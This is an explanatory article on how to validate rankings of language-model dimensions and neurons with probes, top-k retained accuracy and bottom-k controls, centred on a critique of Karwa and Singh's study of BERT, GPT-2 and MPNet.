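# Testing whether a feature-importance ranking is valid: top-k accuracy, bottom-k controls and cross-property transfer

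## What a ranking of dimensions claims, and a study that tests one

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer of the network represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length d. Each of the d coordinates is a dimension. In BERT, a small language model that Google released in 2018 and the subject of much of this research, d is 768. Researchers call a coordinate a neuron when it is the activation of a single unit in the network, but usage is loose. In their survey of the field, *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021) use the word for any single dimension of any component's output.

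A feature-importance ranking orders dimensions by how much information they carry about some property of the text. The property may be grammatical, such as whether a sentence is negated or in the past tense, or practically useful, such as whether the answer a model is about to give is false. Sajjad and colleagues report that people hope to use such rankings to steer a model by adjusting a few neurons, shrink it by removing the useless ones, and find the neurons behind a bias. All of these uses depend on the ranking being right, but there is no known correct ranking to compare it with.

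Researchers instead use a probe, a small classifier, usually logistic regression, that multiplies each dimension by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the property is present. If the probe does well on sentences outside its training data, the representation holds information about the property. To test a ranking, researchers train probes on parts of the representation, such as only the highest-ranked or only the lowest-ranked dimensions, and compare their accuracies.

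A toy example with invented numbers shows what can go right and wrong. Suppose a model has only four dimensions and is given three plain sentences (A, B and C) and their negations.

| Sentence | Dim. 1 | Dim. 2 | Dim. 3 | Dim. 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain A | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Plain B | 0.2 | 6.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Plain C | 0.3 | 4.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Negated A | 0.7 | 3.0 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| Negated B | 0.8 | 7.0 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
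| Negated C | 0.9 | 5.0 | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| Difference between class means | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.2 |

Ordering the dimensions by the last row gives the ranking 4, 2, 1, 3. A probe that uses only dimension 4 can label all six sentences correctly with a threshold of 1.0, so the top of the ranking looks excellent. But dimension 2 should not be second. Its values for the plain sentences (2, 4, 6) interleave with those for the negated ones (3, 5, 7), so no threshold labels more than four of the six correctly. Dimension 1 is dimension 4 at half the scale, so it also separates the classes perfectly, and it ranks third only because its values are small.

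*On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (Antverg and Belinkov, 2021) defines a ranking as a permutation of the numbers 1 to d, and the top-k subset as its first k entries. Ideally, for every k, those k dimensions would hold more information about the property than any other k. Every ranking in use relies on heuristics instead, for two reasons. First, finding even one such best subset is NP-hard, so no known method is both exact and fast in general, and BERT's 768 dimensions contain roughly 2 × 10²² subsets of size ten. Second, the ideal ranking may not exist, because the best pair of dimensions need not include the best single one.

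### How rankings are made

The shortcut that takes the least computation is to score each dimension separately and sort by score. *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection* (Guyon and Elisseeff, 2003) describes this practice in fields such as gene-expression analysis, where a study might have tens of thousands of variables and fewer than a hundred patients. The score can be the correlation between the variable and the label, or the accuracy of a classifier that uses only that variable. It can also be mutual information, the average number of bits by which knowing the variable's value reduces uncertainty about the label.

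The difference between class means belongs to the same family. Antverg and Belinkov call their version "Probeless" because it uses no classifier. They average the vectors for each label, take the absolute difference in each coordinate, and sum over all pairs of labels if there are more than two. A recent variant deals with part of the scale problem in the toy table. *NeuroActiSep* (Derogar Odolou, Nazari and Salehi, 2026) ranks neurons in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters by how strongly they indicate, before the model writes anything, that its answer will be false. It multiplies each neuron's difference in means by the length of the vector through which that neuron writes to the rest of the network, so a neuron with large activations but weak output connections gets a low score.

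Scoring dimensions one at a time doesn't show how they combine. Two dimensions that are useless individually may be decisive when used together, and near-duplicates will rank next to each other at the top even though the second usually adds little to the first. However, Guyon and Elisseeff show that two variables with the same class separation are better than one if their noise is independent, because averaging them cuts the noise by a factor of √2.

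A second approach trains one linear probe on all d dimensions and ranks them by the absolute size of their weights. This ranking depends on the penalty used to keep the weights small. In the toy table, dimension 4 is always twice dimension 1, so all weights w₁ and w₄ that satisfy w₁ + 2w₄ = c give identical predictions. For positive c, an L1 penalty, which is the sum of the absolute weights, is lowest at w₁ = 0 and w₄ = c/2. Dimension 1 then drops to the bottom of the ranking, tied with the useless dimension 3. An L2 penalty, which is the sum of the squared weights, is lowest at w₁ = c/5 and w₄ = 2c/5, so dimension 1 keeps half the weight of dimension 4. If the two dimensions had the same scale, every way of splitting the weight between them would give the same L1 penalty, and the split would be arbitrary.

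Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, combine both penalties (the elastic net) to find individual neurons as well as correlated groups. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, use L1 alone to look for neurons that predict false answers. Their probe gives most neurons a weight of exactly zero, and they keep only the neurons with positive weights, about one in ten thousand in Google's Gemma 3 4B.

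Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020), in *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, distrust rankings by weight because weights are affected by collinearity, variance and regularization. They prefer to choose dimensions by performance. The natural way to do this is a greedy search, which finds the single dimension that best predicts the property on held-out data, then repeatedly adds the dimension that improves the prediction most. With an ordinary probe, this requires training a new classifier for every candidate at every step, or some 38,000 classifiers to pick 50 of BERT's 768 dimensions.

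They get around this with a Gaussian classifier. For each value v of the property (past and present, say), they fit a multivariate normal distribution with mean μᵥ and covariance Σᵥ to the vectors that have that value, then classify a new vector by Bayes' rule. Restricting a normal distribution to a subset of dimensions only requires deleting the other entries from μᵥ and the other rows and columns from Σᵥ, so one round of fitting yields a classifier for every possible subset. The method assumes that the dimensions are normally distributed, which some are not. *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (2022) reports that the Gaussian method's estimate of mutual information sometimes falls as dimensions are added to the subset, and can even turn negative. True mutual information never falls when a dimension is added, so the error comes from the fitted model.

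These methods differ in what a low rank means. Under a one-at-a-time score, a dimension near the bottom carries little information by itself, or little that the score can detect. Under greedy selection, it adds little to the dimensions already chosen, which is a much weaker claim. For example, once dimension 4 is chosen, dimension 1 adds nothing and can rank last, even though it is perfectly informative by itself. A low L1 weight can likewise mean that a dimension is either uninformative or redundant. Whether the bottom of a ranking should contain little information therefore depends on the method.

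Single dimensions may also not be the right thing to rank. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) point out in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* that a feed-forward block applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which makes individual neurons more likely to be meaningful. The residual stream, the running sum that layers read from and add to, has no such step. In principle, one could rotate all its vectors, adjust the weights that read and write them, and have the same model with different coordinates. So, apart from quirks of training, there is no reason to expect a property to line up with a few dimensions.

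### Five claims

When a probe does well on the top-ranked dimensions, a reader may take the result as support for at least five different claims.

The most modest claim is sufficiency, meaning that the top-k subset is enough to decode the property about as well as the full representation. This holds in the toy table with k = 1. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues make a claim of this type. They report that, averaged over 36 languages, 35 of BERT's 768 dimensions are enough to capture a reasonable amount of the information about grammatical attributes such as number and tense, with diminishing returns from adding more.

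Ordering is the claim that, throughout the list, higher-ranked dimensions are more informative than lower-ranked ones. A ranking can be sufficient without being correctly ordered. For example, the toy ranking is sufficient at k = 1, but its second dimension is out of order.

A subset of dimensions is specific to negation if it is informative about negation and much less informative about tense, voice or any other property. We can't tell from the toy table whether dimension 4 is specific to negation. If the three negated sentences were also the three longest, dimension 4 might track length and still give the same accuracy on these six sentences.

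A further claim is uniqueness, which means that no other subset of similar size would have done as well. People easily make this claim without meaning to, because a phrase like "the negation neurons" implies it. Dimension 1 is a counterexample in the toy case. In large models, the usual reason the claim fails is redundancy. Many dimensions carry the same information, so many subsets work equally well.

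Finally, a ranking can also claim that the model uses the top-ranked dimensions to produce its output. A probe is separate from the model, so its success shows only that the information is present. Antverg and Belinkov found that the information a model encodes overlaps with the information it uses, but the two are not identical. The direct test of use is an intervention that changes the chosen dimensions while the model runs and checks whether the output changes in the expected way.

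*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) found neurons that can detect false answers but that the model seems to use only a little. The paper repeated the search by Gao and colleagues on Gemma 3 4B, with stricter labels. On the trivia dataset TriviaQA, its L1 probe kept 9 of 348,160 neurons. Those nine detected false answers with an AUROC of 0.811, meaning that a randomly chosen false answer scored higher than a randomly chosen true one 81% of the time. Setting the nine to zero lowered the model's accuracy from 49.6% to 47.2%. Zeroing random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 48.2%, a difference of one percentage point.

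The results gave little support for the uniqueness of the selected neurons. Across three datasets, 19 of the 22 selected neurons correlated above 0.7 with at least one neuron outside the selection. When Cavus and colleagues refitted the probe with an L2 penalty and took the same number of top-ranked neurons, between none and a quarter of the original selection reappeared. They conclude that detection and localization need separate evaluation. That seems right, and it applies to grammatical properties as much as to false answers.

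### Early tests of rankings

Testing a ranking by training on its top entries is older than language models. In 2003, Guyon and Elisseeff's checklist for practitioners included ranking the variables, training a sequence of predictors on growing subsets from the top, and checking whether a smaller subset performs as well as a larger one. They wanted good predictors that needed few resources, and they warned against confusing relevance with usefulness, because a useful subset may leave out many variables that are relevant but redundant.

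Dalvi and colleagues applied such tests to the neurons of language models. They used recurrent networks, the predecessors of transformers, trained for translation and next-word prediction. They ranked the neurons by their weights in an elastic-net probe trained on tasks such as part-of-speech tagging, then kept only the top or bottom 10, 15 or 20% and measured accuracy in two ways. In the first, which they call masking-out, they left the trained probe unchanged and set all other neurons to zero in the test data. In the second, they trained a new probe on the kept neurons.

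The two procedures give very different accuracies for the bottom-ranked neurons. For English parts of speech in the translation model, the probe reached 93.5% on all neurons. With masking, it scored 69.8% on the top tenth of neurons and 15.8% on the bottom tenth. After retraining, it scored 89.1% on the top tenth and 80.6% on the bottom tenth.

The masking result is close to circular, because the ranking consists of the probe's own weights and the neurons at the bottom are therefore those the probe hardly relies on. Retraining tests how much information the neurons hold, and by that measure the lowest tenth (some 200 neurons) held a good deal. Dalvi and colleagues sensibly concluded that information is spread unevenly across the network, with more of it in the top-ranked neurons. However, a baseline that gives each word its most frequent tag scores 91.6% on the same task, so 80.6% requires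 only rough information about which word it is, and even the full probe is only about two points ahead of the baseline.

The paper also includes early versions of two later checks. Dalvi and colleagues intersected the top neurons for different properties and found some shared by all forms of adjective and others specific to comparatives and superlatives. They also silenced neurons in the translation model itself, mainly using a different ranking that favours neurons with close counterparts in independently trained networks. Removing the top 50 neurons in that ranking lowered BLEU, a standard score for translation quality, by 15 to 20 points, while removing the bottom 50 lowered it by half a point. Silencing neurons in the order of the part-of-speech ranking did less damage, which is unsurprising because a neuron can be informative about grammar without being among those that matter most for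 translation.

### The study by Karwa and Singh

In *Disentangling Linguistic Features with Dimension-Wise Analysis of Vector Embeddings*, a workshop paper from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Karwa and Singh (2025) built a ranking and tested it with three checks of this kind. The paper is a good case for examining what such checks can establish because its design is simple and it reports enough detail to trace each number to a procedure. The models, BERT, GPT-2 and MPNet, are small and old by current standards. Karwa and Singh cite limited computing resources and say that larger, newer models would test how general their method is.

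The data are pairs of short sentences that differ in one property. Google's gemini-1.5-flash generated 1,000 pairs for each of nine properties, in batches of 100, from a prompt that described the property and gave a few examples. A tenth set pairs unrelated sentences as a control.

| Property | First sentence | Second sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | The project is successful. | The project is not successful. |
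| Polarity | She passed the exam. | She failed the exam. |
| Tense | The river flows swiftly. | The river flowed swiftly. |
| Voice | The team won the game. | The game was won by the team. |
| Definiteness | The bird flew away. | A bird flew away. |
| Factuality | The car is red. | The car could be red. |
| Quantity | I ate two cookies. | I ate several cookies. |
| Intensifier | The task is easy. | The task is surprisingly easy. |
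| Synonym | The music was calming. | The music was soothing. |
| Control | They sound excited. | The farmer has 20 sheep. |

The probe has to predict each sentence's position in its pair, 0 for the first and 1 for the second. This works only if the order is consistent, and Karwa and Singh had to add instructions to the prompt to enforce it. On manual inspection, more than 99% of the sampled pairs had the right order and differed minimally. In the control set the label means nothing, so a sound method should find no signal there. Synonym pairs come close to this ideal, since neither word naturally comes first.

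In four of these examples (negation, voice, factuality and intensifier), the second sentence is also longer than the first. If the full sets follow the same pattern, a dimension that tracks length could do well on several properties.

Karwa and Singh average the model's final-layer outputs over a sentence's tokens to get one vector of 768 numbers per sentence. These numbers are layer outputs rather than neuron activations, so the doubt that Gurnee and colleagues raise about single coordinates applies to them.

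Each dimension's score then combines three statistics. The first is a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which checks whether the dimension shifts consistently within pairs. The test subtracts the second sentence's value from the first's in each of the 1,000 pairs, ranks the differences by absolute size, and adds up the ranks of the positive ones. If there is no shift, the total should be near 250,000, about half the sum of all ranks. A total far from that in either direction gives a small p-value.

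The second statistic is mutual information between the dimension, cut into ten bins with equal numbers of sentences, and the label. The third comes from recursive feature elimination: train a logistic regression on all dimensions, discard those with the smallest weights, train again, and continue until 20 remain (the captions of the paper's charts give 25). Survivors score the absolute value of their final weight, and all others score zero. The importance score of a dimension for a property is then

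importance = 0.6 · s(−log p) + 0.2 · s(M) + 0.2 · s(R)

where p is the Wilcoxon p-value, M the mutual information, R the elimination weight, and s rescales each quantity so that the smallest value among the 768 dimensions becomes 0 and the largest 1. (The paper's wording has p itself rescaled, but the smallest p would then be 0 and its logarithm infinite, so the rescaling must come after the logarithm if the score is to stay between 0 and 1.) The name of the score varies. Karwa and Singh call it Embedding Dimension Impact in the abstract of the workshop version and Embedding Dimension Importance in the preprint.

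The weights 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 are based on the paper's own trials, in which the Wilcoxon test was a strong predictor of importance. Oddly, the test uses differences within sentence pairs, whereas the probes later used to evaluate the ranking take one sentence at a time.

In the toy table, dimension 2 rises by exactly 1.0 in every pair, so the Wilcoxon test gives it the same score as dimensions 1 and 4, although it is of little use to a probe. Mutual information ignores the pairing and does separate them. With two bins instead of ten, dimension 4 scores 1 bit and dimension 2 only 0.08. But mutual information has a third of the Wilcoxon test's weight, so a dimension with a tiny but perfectly regular shift can rank high and still be of little use to a probe.

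The rescaling stretches each property's own range to run from 0 to 1, so a high score means a dimension is strong relative to the others for the same property, which may all be weak. A dimension that doesn't survive elimination has R = 0, so its score cannot exceed 0.8, the threshold above which Karwa and Singh single out dimensions as most relevant. They don't correct for running 768 significance tests per property, arguing that they use the p-values as weights rather than to decide which dimensions are significant. This is reasonable for a ranking, since the usual corrections would leave the order almost unchanged.

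The reference for all three checks is a logistic regression trained on all 768 dimensions to tell first sentences from second ones, with test accuracy A. For each property, the checks run as follows.

*Highest-ranked dimensions*

1. Sort the dimensions by importance, highest first, and set k = 1.
2. Train a new logistic regression on the top k dimensions and measure its accuracy on the test sentences.
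3. If the accuracy is at least 0.95 × A, stop and report k. Otherwise add the next dimension and return to step 2.

*Lowest-ranked dimensions*

1. Sort the dimensions by importance, lowest first, and take the first 100.
2. Train a new logistic regression on them and report its test accuracy, which should be near chance (0.5).

*Dimensions from other properties*

1. For each of the nine other sets, including the control, take the 25 dimensions with the highest importance for that set.
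2. Train a new logistic regression on those 25, with the sentences and labels of the current property.
3. Report the nine test accuracies. Karwa and Singh expect them to be generally below both A and the accuracy of the property's own top dimensions.

The first check concerns sufficiency, the second ordering and the third specificity. Their accuracies are not directly comparable because the subsets differ in size; k varies by property in the first check and is fixed at 100 and 25 in the others. All three checks retrain the probe, as Dalvi and colleagues do in their second procedure, so they measure what information a subset holds. Karwa and Singh leave to future work whether BERT or GPT-2 relies on the top-ranked dimensions. They suggest testing this by replacing those dimensions with their average values and observing what is lost.

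## Top-k retained accuracy: the highest-ranked dimensions against the full representation

For the first check, let A(k) be the test accuracy of a probe that sees only the k highest-ranked dimensions, and A(full) the test accuracy of a probe that sees all d. The usual measure is the retained share, A(k) / A(full). A better one first subtracts c, the accuracy that guessing would give:

chance-corrected share = (A(k) − c) / (A(full) − c)

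c is 0.5 when the two labels are equally common, as in Karwa and Singh's sentence pairs. When one label is more common, c is the accuracy of always guessing that label. For AUROC, the usual measure in work on false answers, c is 0.5 regardless of how common each label is.

### Why chance accuracy matters

Karwa and Singh accept the first k at which A(k) reaches 95% of A(full). On their control set, which contains no signal, the full BERT probe scored 0.52. This puts the threshold at 0.95 × 0.52 = 0.494, which is below chance, so a probe that guesses at random will pass more often than not. A single useless dimension passed for BERT, GPT-2 and MPNet. Karwa and Singh correctly attribute this to the low baseline.

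The retained share is meaningful only when A(full) is clearly above chance, with or without the chance correction. The corrected share's denominator is 0.02 for BERT, which is within sampling error of zero, and negative for GPT-2, whose full probe scored 0.4725.

The correction matters most when the full probe is better than chance but not by much. For synonyms, the full BERT probe scored 0.74, so the 95% line is at 0.703. The full probe gains 0.24 over chance and the line asks for only 0.203 of that, or about 85%. In general, a line at 95% of raw accuracy asks for this share of the gain:

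1 − 0.05 × A(full) / (A(full) − c)

With chance accuracy c = 0.5, a threshold of 95% of full accuracy requires 90% of the gain over chance when the full probe is perfect, but only 70% when it scores 0.60. The required share falls to zero when the full probe scores 0.526, and below that score the threshold is under chance. A threshold that requires 95% of the gain is c + 0.95 × (A(full) − c), which is 0.728 for the synonyms.

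### How many dimensions the three models needed

The appendices of the paper give A(full) and the first k to reach the 95% line for every property and model.

| Property | BERT: A(full) | k | GPT-2: A(full) | k | MPNet: A(full) | k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 0.9975 | 4 | 1.0000 | 1 | 0.9975 | 16 |
| Polarity | 0.9775 | 8 | 0.9975 | 28 | 0.9850 | 6 |
| Quantity | 1.0000 | 9 | 0.9975 | 8 | 0.9950 | 20 |
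| Negation | 0.9925 | 11 | 0.9850 | 6 | 0.9750 | 26 |
| Tense | 0.9975 | 11 | 0.9950 | 76 | 0.9925 | 17 |
| Intensifier | 0.9925 | 19 | 1.0000 | 4 | 0.9000 | 347 |
| Definiteness | 0.9450 | 25 | 0.9575 | 1 | 0.9000 | 1 |
| Voice | 1.0000 | 30 | 1.0000 | 1 | 0.9175 | 263 |
| Synonym | 0.7400 | 392 | 0.6300 | 26 | 0.6025 | 7 |
| Control | 0.5200 | 1 | 0.4725 | 1 | 0.4800 | 1 |

Karwa and Singh conclude that fewer than 12 dimensions are enough for most properties. Excluding the control set, this is true for five of nine properties in BERT, six in GPT-2 and three in MPNet. Still, some properties need strikingly few dimensions. On factuality, four of BERT's 768 dimensions, about 0.5%, nearly match the full probe.

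The same property can need very different numbers of dimensions in different models. Voice takes 1 dimension in GPT-2, 30 in BERT and 263 in MPNet. A large k may mean that the model spreads the information over many dimensions, or that the ranking placed the useful dimensions too low. Top-k accuracy alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

A small k can also mislead. For synonyms, MPNet needs 7 dimensions and BERT 392, which looks as if MPNet concentrates the information far more. But MPNet's full probe scores only 0.6025, so its seven dimensions had to reach just 0.572, while BERT's had to reach 0.703. (BERT's 0.74 is itself a surprise. Karwa and Singh regard the order of two synonyms as arbitrary, but a score so far above chance suggests that the generating model ordered them with some regularity, perhaps by putting the more common word first.)

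A small k also does not show that the probe detects the property the researchers intended. For example, GPT-2's single dimension for voice might only track sentence length.

A summary table in the main text also lists accuracies for the top-ranked dimensions, but they don't match the figures above. For example, it gives BERT 0.94 for tense, where the stopping rule would have required almost 0.948. Every accuracy in that table is a multiple of 1/300, while those in the appendices are multiples of 1/400, so the two sets probably come from different test splits. Dividing an accuracy from one set by an accuracy from the other would not give a valid retained share.

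### The full representation is a reference, not an upper bound

A probe trained on all dimensions can score lower than one trained on fewer, although Karwa and Singh describe the full probe as an upper bound. The bound would hold for an ideal classifier, because adding a feature never raises the error of the Bayes classifier, which uses the true probabilities (*Pre-Selection of Independent Binary Features*, 2012). Adding a feature can raise the error of a classifier trained on limited data, an effect known as the peaking phenomenon. The probe must estimate a weight for each dimension, and even a dimension without information will get a nonzero weight because it correlates with the labels by accident in the training data. Karwa and Singh's full probe fits 768 weights to what appear to be 1,600 sentences, and on BERT's control set a single dimension outscored it.

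The effect is larger in current work on wrong answers, where a layer may have more than ten thousand neurons. In *Readable but Not Controllable*, Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters answering medical questions. They ranked the neurons in one layer by how well each separates wrong answers from right ones, then trained probes on growing subsets. AUROC rose until the subset had roughly 300 to 750 neurons, then fell as they added the rest of the layer.

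| Model | Selected neurons | Whole layer, L2 penalty | Chance-corrected share | Whole layer, L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral 7B | 0.808 | 0.769 | 114% | 0.804 |
| Meditron 7B | 0.796 | 0.782 | 105% | 0.800 |
| PMC-LLaMA 7B | 0.767 | 0.739 | 112% | 0.766 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.863 | 0.815 | 115% | 0.854 |

A subset cannot hold more information than the layer that contains it, even when its share is above 100%. A probe with an L1 penalty also starts from the whole layer but discards most of the neurons during training, and its accuracy is within 0.01 of that of the selected neurons in every model (last column). The other full-layer probe therefore did worse because of its penalty. The ranking doesn't explain the improvement either, since random subsets of 500 neurons also beat the full layer. A fair reference is the best probe one can train on the full representation, with the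 type and strength of the penalty tuned on validation data.

The reference representation must also include the subset's coordinates. Derogar Odolou and colleagues found that 16 selected neurons detect false answers on TriviaQA better than a linear probe on the last layer's residual stream. This is a useful comparison of detectors, but it doesn't measure a retained share, because those neurons are not coordinates of the residual stream. The linear probe was also not a very strong baseline, since replacing it with a small neural network raised AUROC from 0.762 to 0.826 for the Mistral model. Within their own ranking, performance rose and then fell as neurons were added, as Vankadaru and colleagues also found. The best curves on TriviaQA peaked at 512 neurons for Mistral and at 256 for the Qwen and Llama models.

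A subset's accuracy can be hard to interpret without the full representation's accuracy for comparison. Cavus and colleagues report how far their sparse probes exceed chance, which is the numerator of the chance-corrected share, but not the denominator. On biomedical questions, eight neurons in Gemma 3 4B reached an AUROC of 0.974, so they must be close to sufficient, because a probe on all neurons could score at most 0.026 higher. On a set of open-domain web questions, four neurons reached 0.628. Either the model's activations hold little information about those answers or the four neurons capture only part of that information, and only a good probe on all neurons could show which.

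### Stopping at the first crossing

Because Karwa and Singh apply their stopping rule to the test sentences, k looks smaller than it should. Measured accuracy fluctuates around true accuracy, and a rule that stops at the first success will tend to stop on a lucky fluctuation. Suppose the line is at 0.95 and a subset's true accuracy is 0.94. On 400 test sentences, the subset will still reach 0.95 about 23% of the time. If it fails, the rule tries again with one more dimension, so a curve that hovers just below the line gets many chances to cross it. (The chances are not independent, because the test sentences stay the same.)

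The remedy is to choose k on validation sentences, then measure A(k) and A(full) once on separate test sentences. This doesn't remove the further inflation that comes from using the test sentences to compute the ranking.

Stopping at the crossing also discards the rest of the curve. Two rankings can report the same k and still be very different, as in this invented example, where the full probe scores 1.00:

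| k | 1 | 2 | 5 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A(k), ranking P | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| A(k), ranking Q | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.95 |

Both rankings cross the 95% threshold at k = 10. In P, the first two dimensions provide most of the accuracy. In Q, the first nine add almost none, and the tenth is either highly predictive on its own, in which case it should have been ranked first, or useful only in combination with some of the others.

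*Error curves for evaluating the quality of feature rankings* argues for using the whole curve, because no single value of k is the obvious choice. If one ranking has higher accuracy than another at nearly every k, it puts more of the relevant features near the top. The study tested whether such curves track the quality of a ranking, using synthetic datasets with 1,000 examples and 100 features whose true importance was known. It replaced the importance values of a growing share of the features, from 5% to all of them, with random numbers, and the curves got worse as the rankings did.

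Training a probe at every k takes a lot of computation when d is large, but the curve usually changes little after the first few dozen dimensions, so k can increase in larger steps from there. The curve also depends on the classifier. Suppose the label is 1 when exactly one of two binary features is 1. Neither feature is informative without the other, so the curve stays at chance until the subset includes both, and a logistic regression would fail even with both.

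To compare many rankings, *A novel evaluation methodology for supervised Feature Ranking algorithms* (2022) averages each curve's scores over all subset sizes. This avoids an arbitrary threshold, but it would need adjusting to suit language models. If two rankings of BERT's dimensions differ only in the first 20 places, those places make up less than 3% of the average. Averaging over a short range, such as k = 1 to 50, would show the difference better.

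### Sufficient, but not necessarily best

Of the five claims, a high retained accuracy supports only sufficiency. Stronger conclusions need other evidence.

Top-k accuracy can't show whether the top k dimensions are in the right order. A logistic regression makes the same predictions whatever order its inputs come in, so BERT's top 11 dimensions for negation would give the same accuracy in any of their 39,916,800 possible orders. The full curve of accuracy against k gives some evidence about order, but each step shows only what a dimension adds to those ranked above it, so a dimension that nearly duplicates an earlier one will look worthless.

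High accuracy on the top k dimensions can show that they hold enough information to predict the label, but not that the remaining dimensions lack it, as dimension 1 in the toy table illustrates. This limit applies to Gao and colleagues, who write that their selection criterion ensures that the chosen neurons fully capture the signals behind false answers. Training a probe on the remaining d − k dimensions tests more directly whether they lack the information. If the probe's accuracy is also close to A(full), the information is redundant.

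Retained accuracy also can't show that the subset is the best of its size. Finding the best subset is NP-hard, and researchers can't check BERT's top 11 dimensions against every alternative.

Researchers can test every subset of a given size when there are only a handful of components. In *Effective Does Not Mean Useful*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied the last layer of an image classifier, which has 12 attention heads (units that move information between positions in the input). They switched heads off while the model ran, testing every subset of 3, 6 or 9 heads. They then compared the best subset of each size with the one that a standard importance score would keep. They used KL divergence, which is zero when the model's output probabilities are unchanged and grows as they move away from the original.

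| Heads kept | KL, best subset | KL, top-ranked subset | Accuracy, best subset | Accuracy, top-ranked subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 12 | 0.081 | 0.212 | 81.47% | 80.58% |
| 6 of 12 | 0.013 | 0.051 | 82.37% | 81.47% |
| 9 of 12 | 0.003 | 0.014 | 81.70% | 81.03% |

The intact model scored 81.92%, so all the subsets look sufficient by accuracy, including the top-ranked ones. But the top-ranked heads disturbed the model's output 2.5 to 5 times as much as the best ones. The search had an advantage because it chose its subsets using the same 448 images the study used to score them, and the best six heads beat the intact model by only two images. The experiment also removed parts of a model rather than training probes, so it is an analogy for rankings of dimensions. Still, it shows that a subset can retain nearly all the accuracy and be far from the best of its size.

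### Recovering the true top k

Chen, Tang and Allen (2025), in *Top-k Feature Importance Ranking*, aim to estimate the ranks of the top k features without error. They assume that every feature j has a true importance φⱼ, which depends on the chosen type of model and importance measure. A feature's true rank is the number of features with a larger absolute importance. Estimating these ranks is more tractable than finding the best subset, because each feature has its own fixed importance.

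Their method, RAMPART, works as follows.

1. Draw a "minipatch", a small random sample of both the examples and the features.
2. Train a model on the minipatch, score its features with any importance measure, and rank them.
3. Repeat many times, and average each feature's rank over the minipatches that include it.
4. Discard the worse half of the features and return to step 1 with the rest. Stop when the pool is close to k.

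Selecting the top 10 of 768 dimensions this way takes six rounds, with pools of 768, 384, 192, 96, 48 and 24. The later rounds concentrate the computation on the dimensions that are hardest to tell apart.

Chen, Tang and Allen prove that the method recovers the top k ranks with high probability under four assumptions. There must be no ties involving the top k. When two features are in the same minipatch, the more important one must rank higher with some probability p above one half. The more important feature must also have the better average rank over minipatches that contain only one of the two. Finally, correct orderings must have wider margins than incorrect ones.

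The number of minipatches needed for an error probability of at most δ grows as (M³/m) × ln(kM/δ), where M is the number of features and m is the number in each minipatch. This bound is very loose. For 768 dimensions, ten per minipatch, k = 10, p = 0.75 and δ = 0.05, the constants from the proof give about 4 × 10¹⁰ minipatches. In the paper's simulations with 500 features, ten of them relevant, about 12,000 were enough for RAMPART to rank features more accurately than the usual importance scores.

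The simulations also provide some support for using accuracy curves to test rankings. Chen, Tang and Allen generated the data, so they knew the true order of the features. When they trained classifiers on growing subsets from the top of each ranking, RAMPART's more accurate rankings gave the lowest classification error. But the features in that experiment were independent of one another, unlike the dimensions of a language model. Chen, Tang and Allen name strong correlation between features as an open problem for their method.

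In the toy table, dimensions 1 and 4 carry identical information, so an importance measure that ignores scale would give them the same value, which breaks the first assumption. Small minipatches also tend to hide redundancy. If each minipatch draws ten dimensions from 768, one that contains one of two duplicates has about a 1% chance of containing the other. Each duplicate will look important when the other is absent, so both are likely to survive the early rounds. Even a ranking that is correct by RAMPART's definition can therefore have redundant dimensions at the top, and its first k dimensions may not be the k from which a probe decodes best.

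## Bottom-k controls: the lowest-ranked dimensions as a null

A ranking passes the bottom-k control if a new probe trained on only the k lowest-ranked dimensions scores near chance. If the probe decodes the property well, the ranking is flawed because substantial information about the property is in the lowest-ranked dimensions. High accuracy on the top-ranked dimensions would not reveal this flaw.

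The outcome can depend on k. In the toy table, the dimensions are ranked 4, 2, 1, 3. Dimension 3 takes the same three values in plain and negated sentences, so any threshold labels exactly three of the six sentences correctly, and the control passes at k = 1. At k = 2 the subset also includes dimension 1, which separates the classes perfectly, so the control fails. This failure reveals a mistake in the ranking, since dimension 1 should have ranked above dimension 2.

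### The scores in three models

The probes that Karwa and Singh trained on the lowest 100 dimensions had these test accuracies:

| Property | BERT | GPT-2 | MPNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 0.5975 | 0.6800 | 0.4825 |
| Polarity | 0.5575 | 0.4700 | 0.6900 |
| Quantity | 0.6425 | 0.6875 | 0.5025 |
| Negation | 0.5800 | 0.5450 | 0.6025 |
| Tense | 0.4625 | 0.4500 | 0.5200 |
| Intensifier | 0.5150 | 0.5825 | 0.4200 |
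| Definiteness | 0.5425 | 0.5000 | 0.4000 |
| Voice | 0.5200 | 0.5325 | 0.3875 |
| Synonym | 0.4625 | 0.3575 | 0.4225 |
| Control | 0.4575 | 0.4400 | 0.4125 |

Interpreting these numbers requires knowing how far from 0.5 a probe can score by chance. *Promises, Pitfalls, and Basic Guidelines for Applying Machine Learning Classifiers*, a guide for psychiatric brain imaging, notes that chance accuracy is guaranteed to be 0.5 only on an infinitely large dataset. On small datasets, classifiers have reached 0.7 with uninformative labels.

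With about 400 test sentences (a fifth of each set), the accuracy of a probe that guesses at random has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 400) = 0.025, so about 95% of its scores would fall between 0.45 and 0.55. One or two of 30 scores should fall outside that range by chance, but 16 do, nine above it and seven below.

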